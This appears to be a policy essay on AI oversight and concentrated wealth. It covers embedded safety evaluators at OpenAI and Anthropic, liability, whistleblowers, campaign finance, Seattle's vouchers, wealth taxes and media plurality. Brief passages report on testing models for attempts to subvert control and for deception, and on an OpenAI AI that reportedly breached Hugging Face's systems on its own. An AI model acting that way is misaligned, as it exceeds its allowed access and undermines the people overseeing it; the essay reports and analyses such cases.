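OpenAI's first agreements, announced in November, are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI, with limits on what they can see. They will look for signs that models try to subvert the methods people use to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR and Goodfire have also signed agreements. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces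 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot looks much more restrictive than what Altman promised.

OpenAI has also influenced what assessors look for. In September it published four areas it wanted them to examine and seven principles for their work, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). A delay is reasonable if the finding is a security hole that criminals could use, but harder to justify if it is only embarrassing.

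Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, nonetheless welcomes the scheme because the assessors are credible and OpenAI let them in voluntarily. The scheme also has some protections against capture. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Apollo Research won the right to explain publicly what limited its work, so readers should at least be able to tell whether a finding of no problems came from a full search or a restricted one.

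Anthropic's arrangement goes further. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company said it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, METR said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much its AI research was speeding up. An independent assessor should be able to contradict a company in this way. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. Outsiders cannot check whether that was the only reason.

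Both schemes depend on the companies' continued consent. An assessor that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if the company never threatens anything. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids this by stationing its own inspectors at power plants and reassigning them after at most seven years. The nuclear industry pays most of the commission's costs through compulsory fees, but a plant can't choose its inspector or stop paying for one it dislikes. Industry money may therefore do little harm if the industry doesn't control who receives it.

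### Competing private regulators

Ball proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI companies. Certification would be voluntary, and certified companies would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Private bodies could hire experts at market salaries and change their methods faster than a government agency could. If one did poor work, the government could rely on the others.

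But companies would choose their own regulator and might prefer a lenient one. According to Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011), growing competition from a third bond-rating agency, Fitch, made the two established agencies' ratings more generous and less informative. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, but the government has to operate them. The proposal would also replace some lawsuits, which anyone harmed can bring, with supervision by a regulator that the company chose.

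*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines how the government should pay private regulators in a similar market, but one that companies would have to join. In its model, a regulator can spend money on good testing or do almost none. Companies see which the regulator has chosen and may choose to behave safely only if the testing is good.

Paying regulators for each violation they catch fails because they earn nothing when their testing deters every violation. Suppose good testing costs 1 unit. A regulator whose testing scares every company into behaving safely loses 1 unit, while one that skips testing loses nothing. Regulators therefore stop testing, and companies stop behaving safely.

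Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators all the time, except when the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. If the payment is 2, a good regulator makes a profit of 1, and a lazy one gets nothing when the government notices its failures. The scheme breaks down if the government seldom notices. Suppose it discovers a quarter of them. A lazy regulator then earns 1.5 on average, more than the good one. To make good testing worthwhile,

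payment × chance of discovery > cost of good testing

so the government would have to pay more than 4 units for work that costs 1. Private regulators can reduce how much expertise a government needs, but they cannot make up for a government that isn't looking.

### Disclosure, whistleblowers and lawsuits

Disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 cost little, and a captured official can't easily stop journalists, investors or foreign governments from reading what a company has published. But the company writes the document, and it only helps if someone reads it. Even simple disclosures have uncertain effects. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that food poisoning fell after restaurants in Los Angeles County had to display hygiene grades, but Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the data and found no such effect. A safety plan for an AI model is harder to read than a one-letter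 hygiene grade, since it may run to dozens of technical pages.

Insiders are more likely to know what the plan leaves out. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before its AI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Employees who can safely take such warnings outside the company can raise a problem even if the regulator doesn't already suspect one.

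Legal protection may not be enough to persuade employees of AI companies to report dangerous conduct. SB 53 protects whistleblowers but doesn't pay them. Even if it gave them 30% of the fine, the most the Securities and Exchange Commission offers, the reward could not exceed $300,000, because the maximum fine is $1 million. An early employee of a leading AI company may own shares worth many times that, and the disclosure could lower their value. Much dangerous conduct in AI is legal, so a law that protects only people who report crimes would not cover those who report it. Rewards can also cause problems, such as exaggerated claims from employees with a grudge.

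Lawsuits give many people the power to act. Anyone harmed can sue without a government's permission or the public's interest, and lawyers may take the case for a share of the winnings. Courts can also force a company to hand over internal documents. In the 1990s, lawsuits exposed research on smoking that tobacco companies had kept private for decades. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach, and the plaintiffs argue that it is no defence that the AI acted on its own. Duball also quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks reducing AI's harms requires robust liability as well as regulation.

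Liability works worst for the largest disasters. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is $10 billion. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap but not close it. Lawsuits also come after the harm, and a rich defendant can outspend most claimants. Companies can require users to settle disputes in private arbitration, or ask legislators for a liability shield like the one OpenAI backed in Illinois.

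These measures depend on one another more than the table shows. A claimant may need an accident report or an insider's documents to prove a case, so a law that weakened disclosure could quietly weaken liability too. But a lawyer may still take up a whistleblower's complaint after a captured agency has ignored it.

### States and company trusts

State laws increase the number of governments a company has to persuade. In most states, voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so even one state can have two officials who don't answer to each other. But the states are less independent of one another than they appear, because the same donors are active across the country and New York cut its law back to resemble California's. Federal preemption could override all the state laws at once.

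Companies have a fair complaint about the cost of following many different laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives this cost as the reason for the December 2025 executive order. A federal minimum that states may exceed, as with the minimum wage, would keep the states as a backup, but it would not give companies the single set of rules they want.

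Company trusts are meant to restrain a company from within. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The trustees have more information than any outside regulator and could act before a harmful release. But according to Fortune's report on the company's plans to go public, Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the vote on almost all other matters, and amendments can change the trust's powers.

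The non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the employees, many of whom had shares to sell, threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him left. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not keep him out when the people whose work and money the company depended on objected. A trust may do better on decisions that harm employees less, but its members would probably need the most courage to use their power when the company was most valuable.

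### Why timing matters

The case for acting soon is partly technical. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, but the argument also applies to milder limits, because a government can't control how companies use AI chips it can't find.

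The paper rates five of these developments as almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, because nobody could reliably delete its copies. It rates six as difficult to reverse, such as the spread of AI chips to places where governments can't track them. The influence of AI companies is one of four it calls reversible. Barnett expects the companies to grow in economic and political power, lobby against restraint and perhaps use their own AI to sway the public. Laws on political money or changes of government could reduce that influence later.

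That rating may understate the problem, because temporary influence can have permanent results. If companies delayed chip tracking by two years and then lost all their power, the untracked chips would still be in circulation. Barnett's table of how the 15 developments affect one another omits this link. It shows company influence worsening only society's dependence on AI and governments' refusal to accept international inspections.

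Delay also weakens limits on computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, in two years it would take about 11,000 at the slow rate and about 28 at the fast rate. Inspectors could still find 11,000 chips, but they almost certainly could not find 28.

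Nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so Barnett recommends acting early. Dickinson would reply that lawmakers who act early understand the technology least, and that their mistakes tend to last. Waiting could also produce a stronger law if public concern keeps growing faster than the companies' influence. Delay matters more for some measures than for others. A government can improve its definition of a good safety plan next year without losing much, but it can't easily add a tracking device to a chip that someone has already bought and hidden. The case for acting early is therefore stronger for tracking devices, mandatory accident reports and whistleblower protection, all of which Barnett recommends, than for detailed rules about how to build a model.

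Some of these steps could strengthen the companies they are meant to restrain. Barnett wants chip production to stay with a few companies and small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips, because a few big sites are easier to monitor. This would also protect the largest chip and cloud companies from competition and make their owners richer. If concentrated wealth does weaken regulation, these steps would make inspection easier but also give the companies more means to influence the officials in charge of the inspectors.

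Legislators who expect more pressure later can at least set the default now. They could pass a limit on computing power that tightens every year unless the legislature votes to stop it, or require licences that expire unless an agency renews them. Companies that wanted weaker rules would then have to win a public vote or a formal decision, whereas under most current laws they only need the government to do nothing.

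## Proposals that act on wealth, political money and media ownership

Some reformers would rather change who has the money, how much of it reaches politics or who controls the news than rely on audits, licences and lawsuits. Those measures are meant to limit the damage from large fortunes but leave the fortunes as they are. If concentrated wealth does weaken both regulation and public knowledge, the reformers' proposals address the cause, but they need support from legislators and voters whom wealth has already influenced.

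The record of these proposals is therefore a rough test of the claim. Some have passed despite opposition from rich people, often through ballot measures or soon after a scandal or a war. If rich people had blocked them all, that would be strong evidence for the claim.

### What American courts allow

Congress can limit how much people give to a candidate, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that it cannot limit how much they spend independently of the campaign. In *Citizens United* (2010), the court extended that freedom to corporations and unions. Two months later, an appeals court allowed unlimited donations to groups that only spend independently, which is how super PACs began.

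In June 2026 the Supreme Court removed another restriction, ruling 6–3 that political parties may spend as much as they like on behalf of their candidates (Roll Call, *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits*, 2026). Limits on what a person may give to a party still stand (Winger, *U.S. Supreme Court Expands the Ability of Political Parties to Spend*, 2026). A donor can give a candidate $3,500 per election and a national party committee $44,300 a year. The ruling therefore helps moderately rich donors support candidates through parties, but it does little for someone who can already give a super PAC $25 million.

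In its 2026 report on AI money in politics, the Campaign Legal Center recommends stricter disclosure, better enforcement of the rule that outside groups stay independent of candidates and parties, and eventually an end to unlimited spending. Congress could pass the first two without much legal risk, since eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure rules in *Citizens United*. Ending unlimited spending would probably take a constitutional amendment or different justices.

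Disclosure can change how voters respond to an advert. In a 2013 experiment, the political scientists Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky found that an attack advert did less damage to its target when viewers learned who had paid for it. But disclosure rules need enforcement. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that two super PACs in the Leading the Future network used shell companies to hide what they were buying. Each sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware corporations that give mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). The complaint went to the Federal Election Commission, which needs four votes to act and can have no more than three members from one party.

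In November 2026, Montana voters approved Initiative 194, an attempt to get around *Citizens United*. Its supporters argue that because states create corporations, a state can decline to give them the power to spend money on elections. Critics doubt that the Supreme Court will accept this argument (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Montana voters take on Citizens United with a ballot initiative*). About 65% of voters supported the measure in a state that Trump won by nearly 20 points (Political Wire, 2026, *Montana Tests a Novel Way Around Citizens United*), so the idea appeals well beyond the left. Other states are watching (Stewart, 2026, *Montana passes I-194 to limit corporate spending on elections*).

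A ban on corporate election spending would affect a lot of money. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026) counted $517 million in such spending months before the midterms, more than in the whole 2024 cycle. But Montana's measure leaves individuals free to spend their own money. If every state copied it, influence over elections would shift from companies to billionaires.

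In *Undoing Citizens United and Reining In Super PACs*, Moore also proposes treating super PACs like other political committees, to which a person may give only $5,000 a year. This limit would have stopped Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz from giving $25 million each. About three-quarters of Maine's voters approved such a limit in 2024, but a federal judge blocked it the next year.

### Seattle's democracy vouchers

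Public funding avoids most of these legal problems because it adds money instead of restricting it. After a series of corruption scandals, New York City began matching small donations with public money in 1988. About 90% of primary candidates typically take part. Seattle voters approved a voucher system in 2015. In each city election, residents receive four $25 vouchers to give to candidates who accept lower limits on donations and spending.

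The economists Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen compared Seattle's council elections in 2017 and 2019 with earlier ones and with elections in other west coast cities. The University of Washington's *Seattle democracy vouchers increase donations, number of candidates in city elections* (2022) reports that the number of donors per race rose by 350% and the number of candidates by 86%. Incumbents also won much less often. Because only one city used vouchers, something else peculiar to Seattle in those years could have caused these changes. In 2019, for example, Amazon put about $1.5 million into the council elections, and most of the candidates it favoured lost.

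Vouchers have done less to change who donates. Yorgason (2024), in *Campaign Finance Vouchers Do Not Expand the Diversity of Donors*, followed 146,626 people who stayed on Seattle's voter rolls from 2005 to 2021. Donating rose most among people who were white, better off or frequent voters, groups that already donated more. There were about 117 new donors near the top of the income scale for every 100 near the bottom. Candidates who ran under the voucher program were also similar to earlier ones in age, sex, race and income.

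Sundberg (2025) reports in *Seattle Renews Its Unique Approach to Public Campaign Financing* that other researchers found voucher donors were younger and poorer. The two findings are compatible on income, because Yorgason also found that voucher users were less wealthy than people who gave cash. Her data leave out anyone who moved to the city or came of age after 2005, which may hide some of the change.

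Cost does not seem to be the main barrier to donating. Only 7.6% of eligible Seattle residents used a voucher in 2021. The City of Seattle reports that 45,747 people returned vouchers in 2025, about 9% of registered voters. In *If We Build It, Only Some Will Come*, Henderson and Han (2022) tested outreach and found that it raised use by nearly 30%, but from a base of 1.26%, and mostly among people who already voted regularly.

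The claim about concentrated wealth, though, depends less on whether donors are representative of the city than on whether candidates rely on a few rich ones. An imbalance of 117 to 100 is much smaller than the one between a billionaire and everybody else. In the city's official *2025 Election Report* (2026), Barnett, Grow and colleagues found that people giving less than $100 made up 65% of donors to citywide council candidates in 2025, up from 42% in 2015. The share of donors from outside Seattle fell from 32% to under 4%, partly because only residents get vouchers.

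Rich donors can still pay for their own adverts. The table covers mayoral election years, and its last column shows independent spending as a share of all the money.

| Year | Given to citywide candidates | Independent spending | Independent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $3.3 million | $0.6 million | 14% |
| 2017 | $4.4 million | $1.3 million | 22% |
| 2021 | $7.0 million | $3.5 million | 33% |
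| 2025 | $5.5 million | $3.4 million | 38% |

Supporters of the programme say that this follows a national trend, and they are probably right, because independent spending has also risen sharply in places without vouchers. Vouchers give candidates enough money to reach voters. In 2025 Katie Wilson, who had never held office, raised 78% of her $1.02 million from vouchers and beat the sitting mayor, Bruce Harrell, who also used them, by 2,011 votes.

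Seattle candidates who face heavy outside spending can ask to raise more cash, but they cannot take more vouchers. If the city let them, courts might block the change, because in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona law that gave candidates extra public money when opponents or outside groups spent more. Raising the voucher limit for all candidates would be legally safer.

Seattle funds its programme with a dedicated property tax that raises $4.5 million a year. In 2025, 59% of voters chose to renew the tax. Oakland's voters approved a similar programme in 2022, but the city has not funded it.

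### Taxing large fortunes

In November 2026, Californians rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, by 52.8% to 47.2% after opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). The health workers' union behind the measure expected it to raise $100 billion. Billionaires spent $378 million to defeat it, less than 0.4% of what the union expected the tax to cost them. That is a smaller share than the families in Petrova's study spent fighting the estate tax.

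Money may not have decided the result. Governor Newsom and the state's main teachers' union also opposed the tax, and opponents warned that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their income tax. Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, argues that Californians have long voted against tax rises. But in the same election they voted to extend a tax on incomes above $371,000, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Voters in Washington and Colorado backed higher taxes on incomes over $1 million, after campaigns that cost far less. The adverts in California would have decided the result if they changed the mind of one voter in 35.

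This case counts against the idea that political spending fails when the public is paying attention. Voters decided the question directly, as they did with data centres, but here the rich won. The rich could outspend a union by ten to one, and a tax on other people's shares is harder to picture than a data centre nearby.

Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans new taxes on financial assets. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) reports that billionaires put $159 million into the measure. Adverts presented it as a way to protect pensions and retirement accounts. It does protect them, but Proposition 40 would not have taxed the pension of anyone with less than a billion dollars. If the adverts led voters to believe it would, the billionaires' spending both misled the public and secured a law that protects their fortunes,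 as the common-cause claim predicts. An inexpensive survey of what voters believed the two measures did would have tested this.

Even a victory would have changed wealth concentration very little. A 5% levy on the 400 richest Americans would take about $400 billion, less than a third of what they gained in the past year. A small annual tax does more over time. After 20 years of a 2% annual tax, a fortune is about a third smaller than it would have been (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

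Europe's experience with annual wealth taxes is discouraging. The OECD's 2018 review found that the number of member countries taxing net wealth fell from twelve in 1990 to four in 2017, and that exemptions and avoidance had kept revenue low. Marius Brülhart and colleagues (2022) found that when a Swiss canton cut its wealth tax by one percentage point, reported wealth rose by at least 43% within six years, with only about a quarter of the increase coming from people moving. In Scandinavia, Katrine Jakobsen and colleagues (2024) estimated that a one-point rise in the top rate eventually reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2%. Reporting therefore seems a bigger problem than wealthy people moving away, and governments can improve it.

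Some wealth taxes have passed against rich people's wishes. In 1952, West Germany imposed a levy of half of many people's assets, payable in instalments over 30 years, to compensate those who had lost everything in the war. Spain added a tax on fortunes above €3 million in 2022, partly because Madrid's regional government had stopped collecting the existing wealth tax. In France, the lower house passed a 2% minimum tax on fortunes above €100 million in February 2025, but the Senate rejected it in June.

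### Antitrust

Antitrust cases can proceed under existing law, before federal judges who serve for life and do not need campaign money. Antitrust is therefore one of the few reforms here that a captured legislature cannot easily stop, although a president can tell the government's lawyers to drop a case.

Antitrust cases are slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. The judge ruled against Google in August 2024 and chose remedies in September 2025. He barred exclusive contracts, including for Google's AI assistant, but refused to make the company sell its browser, partly because AI companies had begun to compete with search.

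A case about AI would probably focus on cloud computing. Microsoft, Amazon and Google invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Federal Trade Commission's staff reported in January 2025 that such deals required the developers to spend much of the money on the investors' cloud services. Banning these terms would make developers less dependent on three suppliers. It would not necessarily make anyone less rich, as Rockefeller's case showed, but it might reduce lobbying, because smaller companies have more reason to leave lobbying to others. Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti found in *Political Power and Market Power* that companies tend to lobby more after they merge, which fits this idea.

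### Sharing AI's profits

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (2020) that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. A company might, for example, agree to give away 20% of annual profits above 1% of the world's output, or roughly $1.2 trillion. Signing would cost it nothing today, so its owners would have little reason to resist. But the promise would be hard to enforce later, because it would come due when the company was most powerful.

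OpenAI has already tried something similar. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in and promised anything beyond that to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap in October 2025, when it was preparing to raise far more money, and gave the non-profit about 26% of the shares instead. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions but let the change go ahead. The original promise lasted only six years, although the shares may turn out to be worth more than what the non-profit would have received under the cap.

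A public fund that owns shares would be harder to abandon. Alaska's voters created such a fund in 1976, the year before oil began to flow through the state's main pipeline, and it pays every resident a yearly dividend. The state owned the land, so it did not have to take anything from an existing owner. To own part of the AI industry, a government would have to buy shares, tax companies or bargain for a stake. Sam Altman suggested in a 2021 essay that large companies pay 2.5% of their value each year in shares. After 20 years, the original owners would hold about 60% of their original stake.

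A government that owns part of an AI company also gains when the company avoids costly rules. Norway limits this problem by investing its oil fund only abroad and keeping each stake small. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, so an American fund that bought only foreign shares would miss most of their profits.

### Measuring who has the public's attention

Limits on media ownership usually apply to one medium at a time, so they would not stop Facebook from buying Fox News. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* (2020), the economist Andrea Prat proposes a test based on how people divide their time:

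attention share = average over all voters of (time spent on the outlet's news / time spent on all news)

Imagine a country of 20 million voters. Ten million get all their news from channel A. Five million split their time equally between channel B and a newspaper, and the other five million split theirs equally between channel B and three other sources. Both channels have ten million viewers. But A has an attention share of 50%, while B has

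(5 million × 1/2 + 5 million × 1/4) / 20 million = 18.75%

A is more dangerous because half the country has no other source. In the simplest version of the model, each voter who can be misled by the news follows one of their sources at random. If a tenth of voters can be misled, A's owner could swing up to 5% of the vote and B's owner just under 2%.

Under the proposal, a merger that took an owner above some threshold would trigger a separate review, because antitrust regulators ordinarily look mainly at prices. Britain has had this kind of review since 2003, when members of the House of Lords forced it into a bill that otherwise loosened ownership rules. These members did not have to stand for election, so they had less to fear from hostile newspapers.

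In 2017 the European Commission saw no competition problem in Rupert Murdoch's 21st Century Fox buying the broadcaster Sky. Britain's competition authority also measured audience attention. It found that Murdoch's companies would have about 10% of it and objected to the deal unless Fox gave up Sky News. Fox agreed to sell the channel to Disney, but Comcast then outbid Fox for Sky as a whole. An American review could have included the same measure for CBS and CNN.

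The measure relies on surveys that mostly record which news sources people use, not how long they use them. Facebook counts as one source, even though its users see stories from many outlets. The measure would also have missed Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, because he owned no other large news source to combine with it. Chatbots would be even harder to count.

Prat also found that people with low incomes and no university education use fewer news sources, and that in rich countries with more unequal incomes, the number of sources people use is more unequal too. The United States was the most unequal on both measures. This is only a correlation, and it concerns income, not wealth, but it suggests that inequality may make some people easier to mislead even if media owners behave no differently.

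### Public media, public computing and citizens' assemblies

*Auntie Knows Best?* (2013), by Stuart Soroka and colleagues, compared the audiences of public and commercial news in six countries. People who watched public broadcasters generally knew more about current affairs, but the benefit varied with the broadcaster's independence, funding and audience.

One objection to public funding is that whoever pays can control the coverage. Orbán's government turned Hungary's public broadcaster into its mouthpiece. In July 2025 the US Congress withdrew $1.1 billion from public broadcasting at the request of President Trump, who had accused it of bias, and the corporation that distributed the money has since closed. Germany protects its broadcasters better. Households pay a fee, an independent commission recommends the amount, and in 2021 the constitutional court ordered an increase that one state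 had blocked. This protection depends on the court staying independent.

Governments have also tried to make technology companies pay for local news. Canada passed a law to do this in 2023 over the companies' objections. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, while Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada. A tax that funded reporters directly would give platforms no reason to remove news. Readers could direct the money through news vouchers, which would leave officials less power over coverage. However, Seattle's experience suggests that the most engaged people would use the vouchers most.

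Publicly funded computing could make academics less dependent on AI companies. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that opened in 2025. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public cluster but left its funding to later budgets. Such machines are large enough to test many models but not to match what the leading companies build, and much of the money spent on them goes to chipmakers. They would add most to public knowledge if the law also gave independent researchers access to the companies' models.

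A citizens' assembly brings together randomly chosen people, who hear evidence over several weekends and then make recommendations. Its members are hard to lobby in advance because nobody knows who they will be. Ireland's assembly recommended legal abortion in 2017, and 66% of voters agreed the following year. But officials choose the question and often the experts, and they can ignore the recommendations. France's president promised to pass on the proposals of a 2019–2020 climate assembly "without filter", and parliament then weakened or dropped many of them. Lobbyists could likewise defeat an assembly's sensible proposals on AI unless those proposals went straight to a referendum, and even a referendum looks less safe after Proposition 40.

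### How quickly any of this could work

Seattle's vouchers were in use less than two years after voters approved them, while the Google case took almost five. Even at the slowest rate cited in *The Closing Window*, the computing power needed for a given AI ability would fall more than 200-fold in five years. A 2% wealth tax passed tomorrow would take until the 2040s to cut any fortune by a third. The union behind Proposition 40 plans to try again in 2028, and it may also have to undo Proposition 42.

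Reforms that take decades cannot be the main defence against AI systems that companies will release next year. Congress could act faster by requiring disclosure of political spending in time for the next election, and governments could fund public computing or local reporters within one budget cycle.

These quicker measures also depend least on the claim about wealth. Public money for reporters would replace some of the advertising income that newspapers lost to Craigslist. Voters would benefit from knowing who paid for an advert, whether the money came from a billionaire or a company with a million shareholders. Vouchers would help candidates in either case. If 9% of roughly 240 million eligible Americans each gave $100, candidates would share about $2.2 billion, nearly 30 times what AI super PACs spent on the midterms. Wealth taxes are the riskiest proposal because, if party polarisation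 or the speed of AI keeps regulation weak, they would raise money for hospitals but leave AI policy much as it is.
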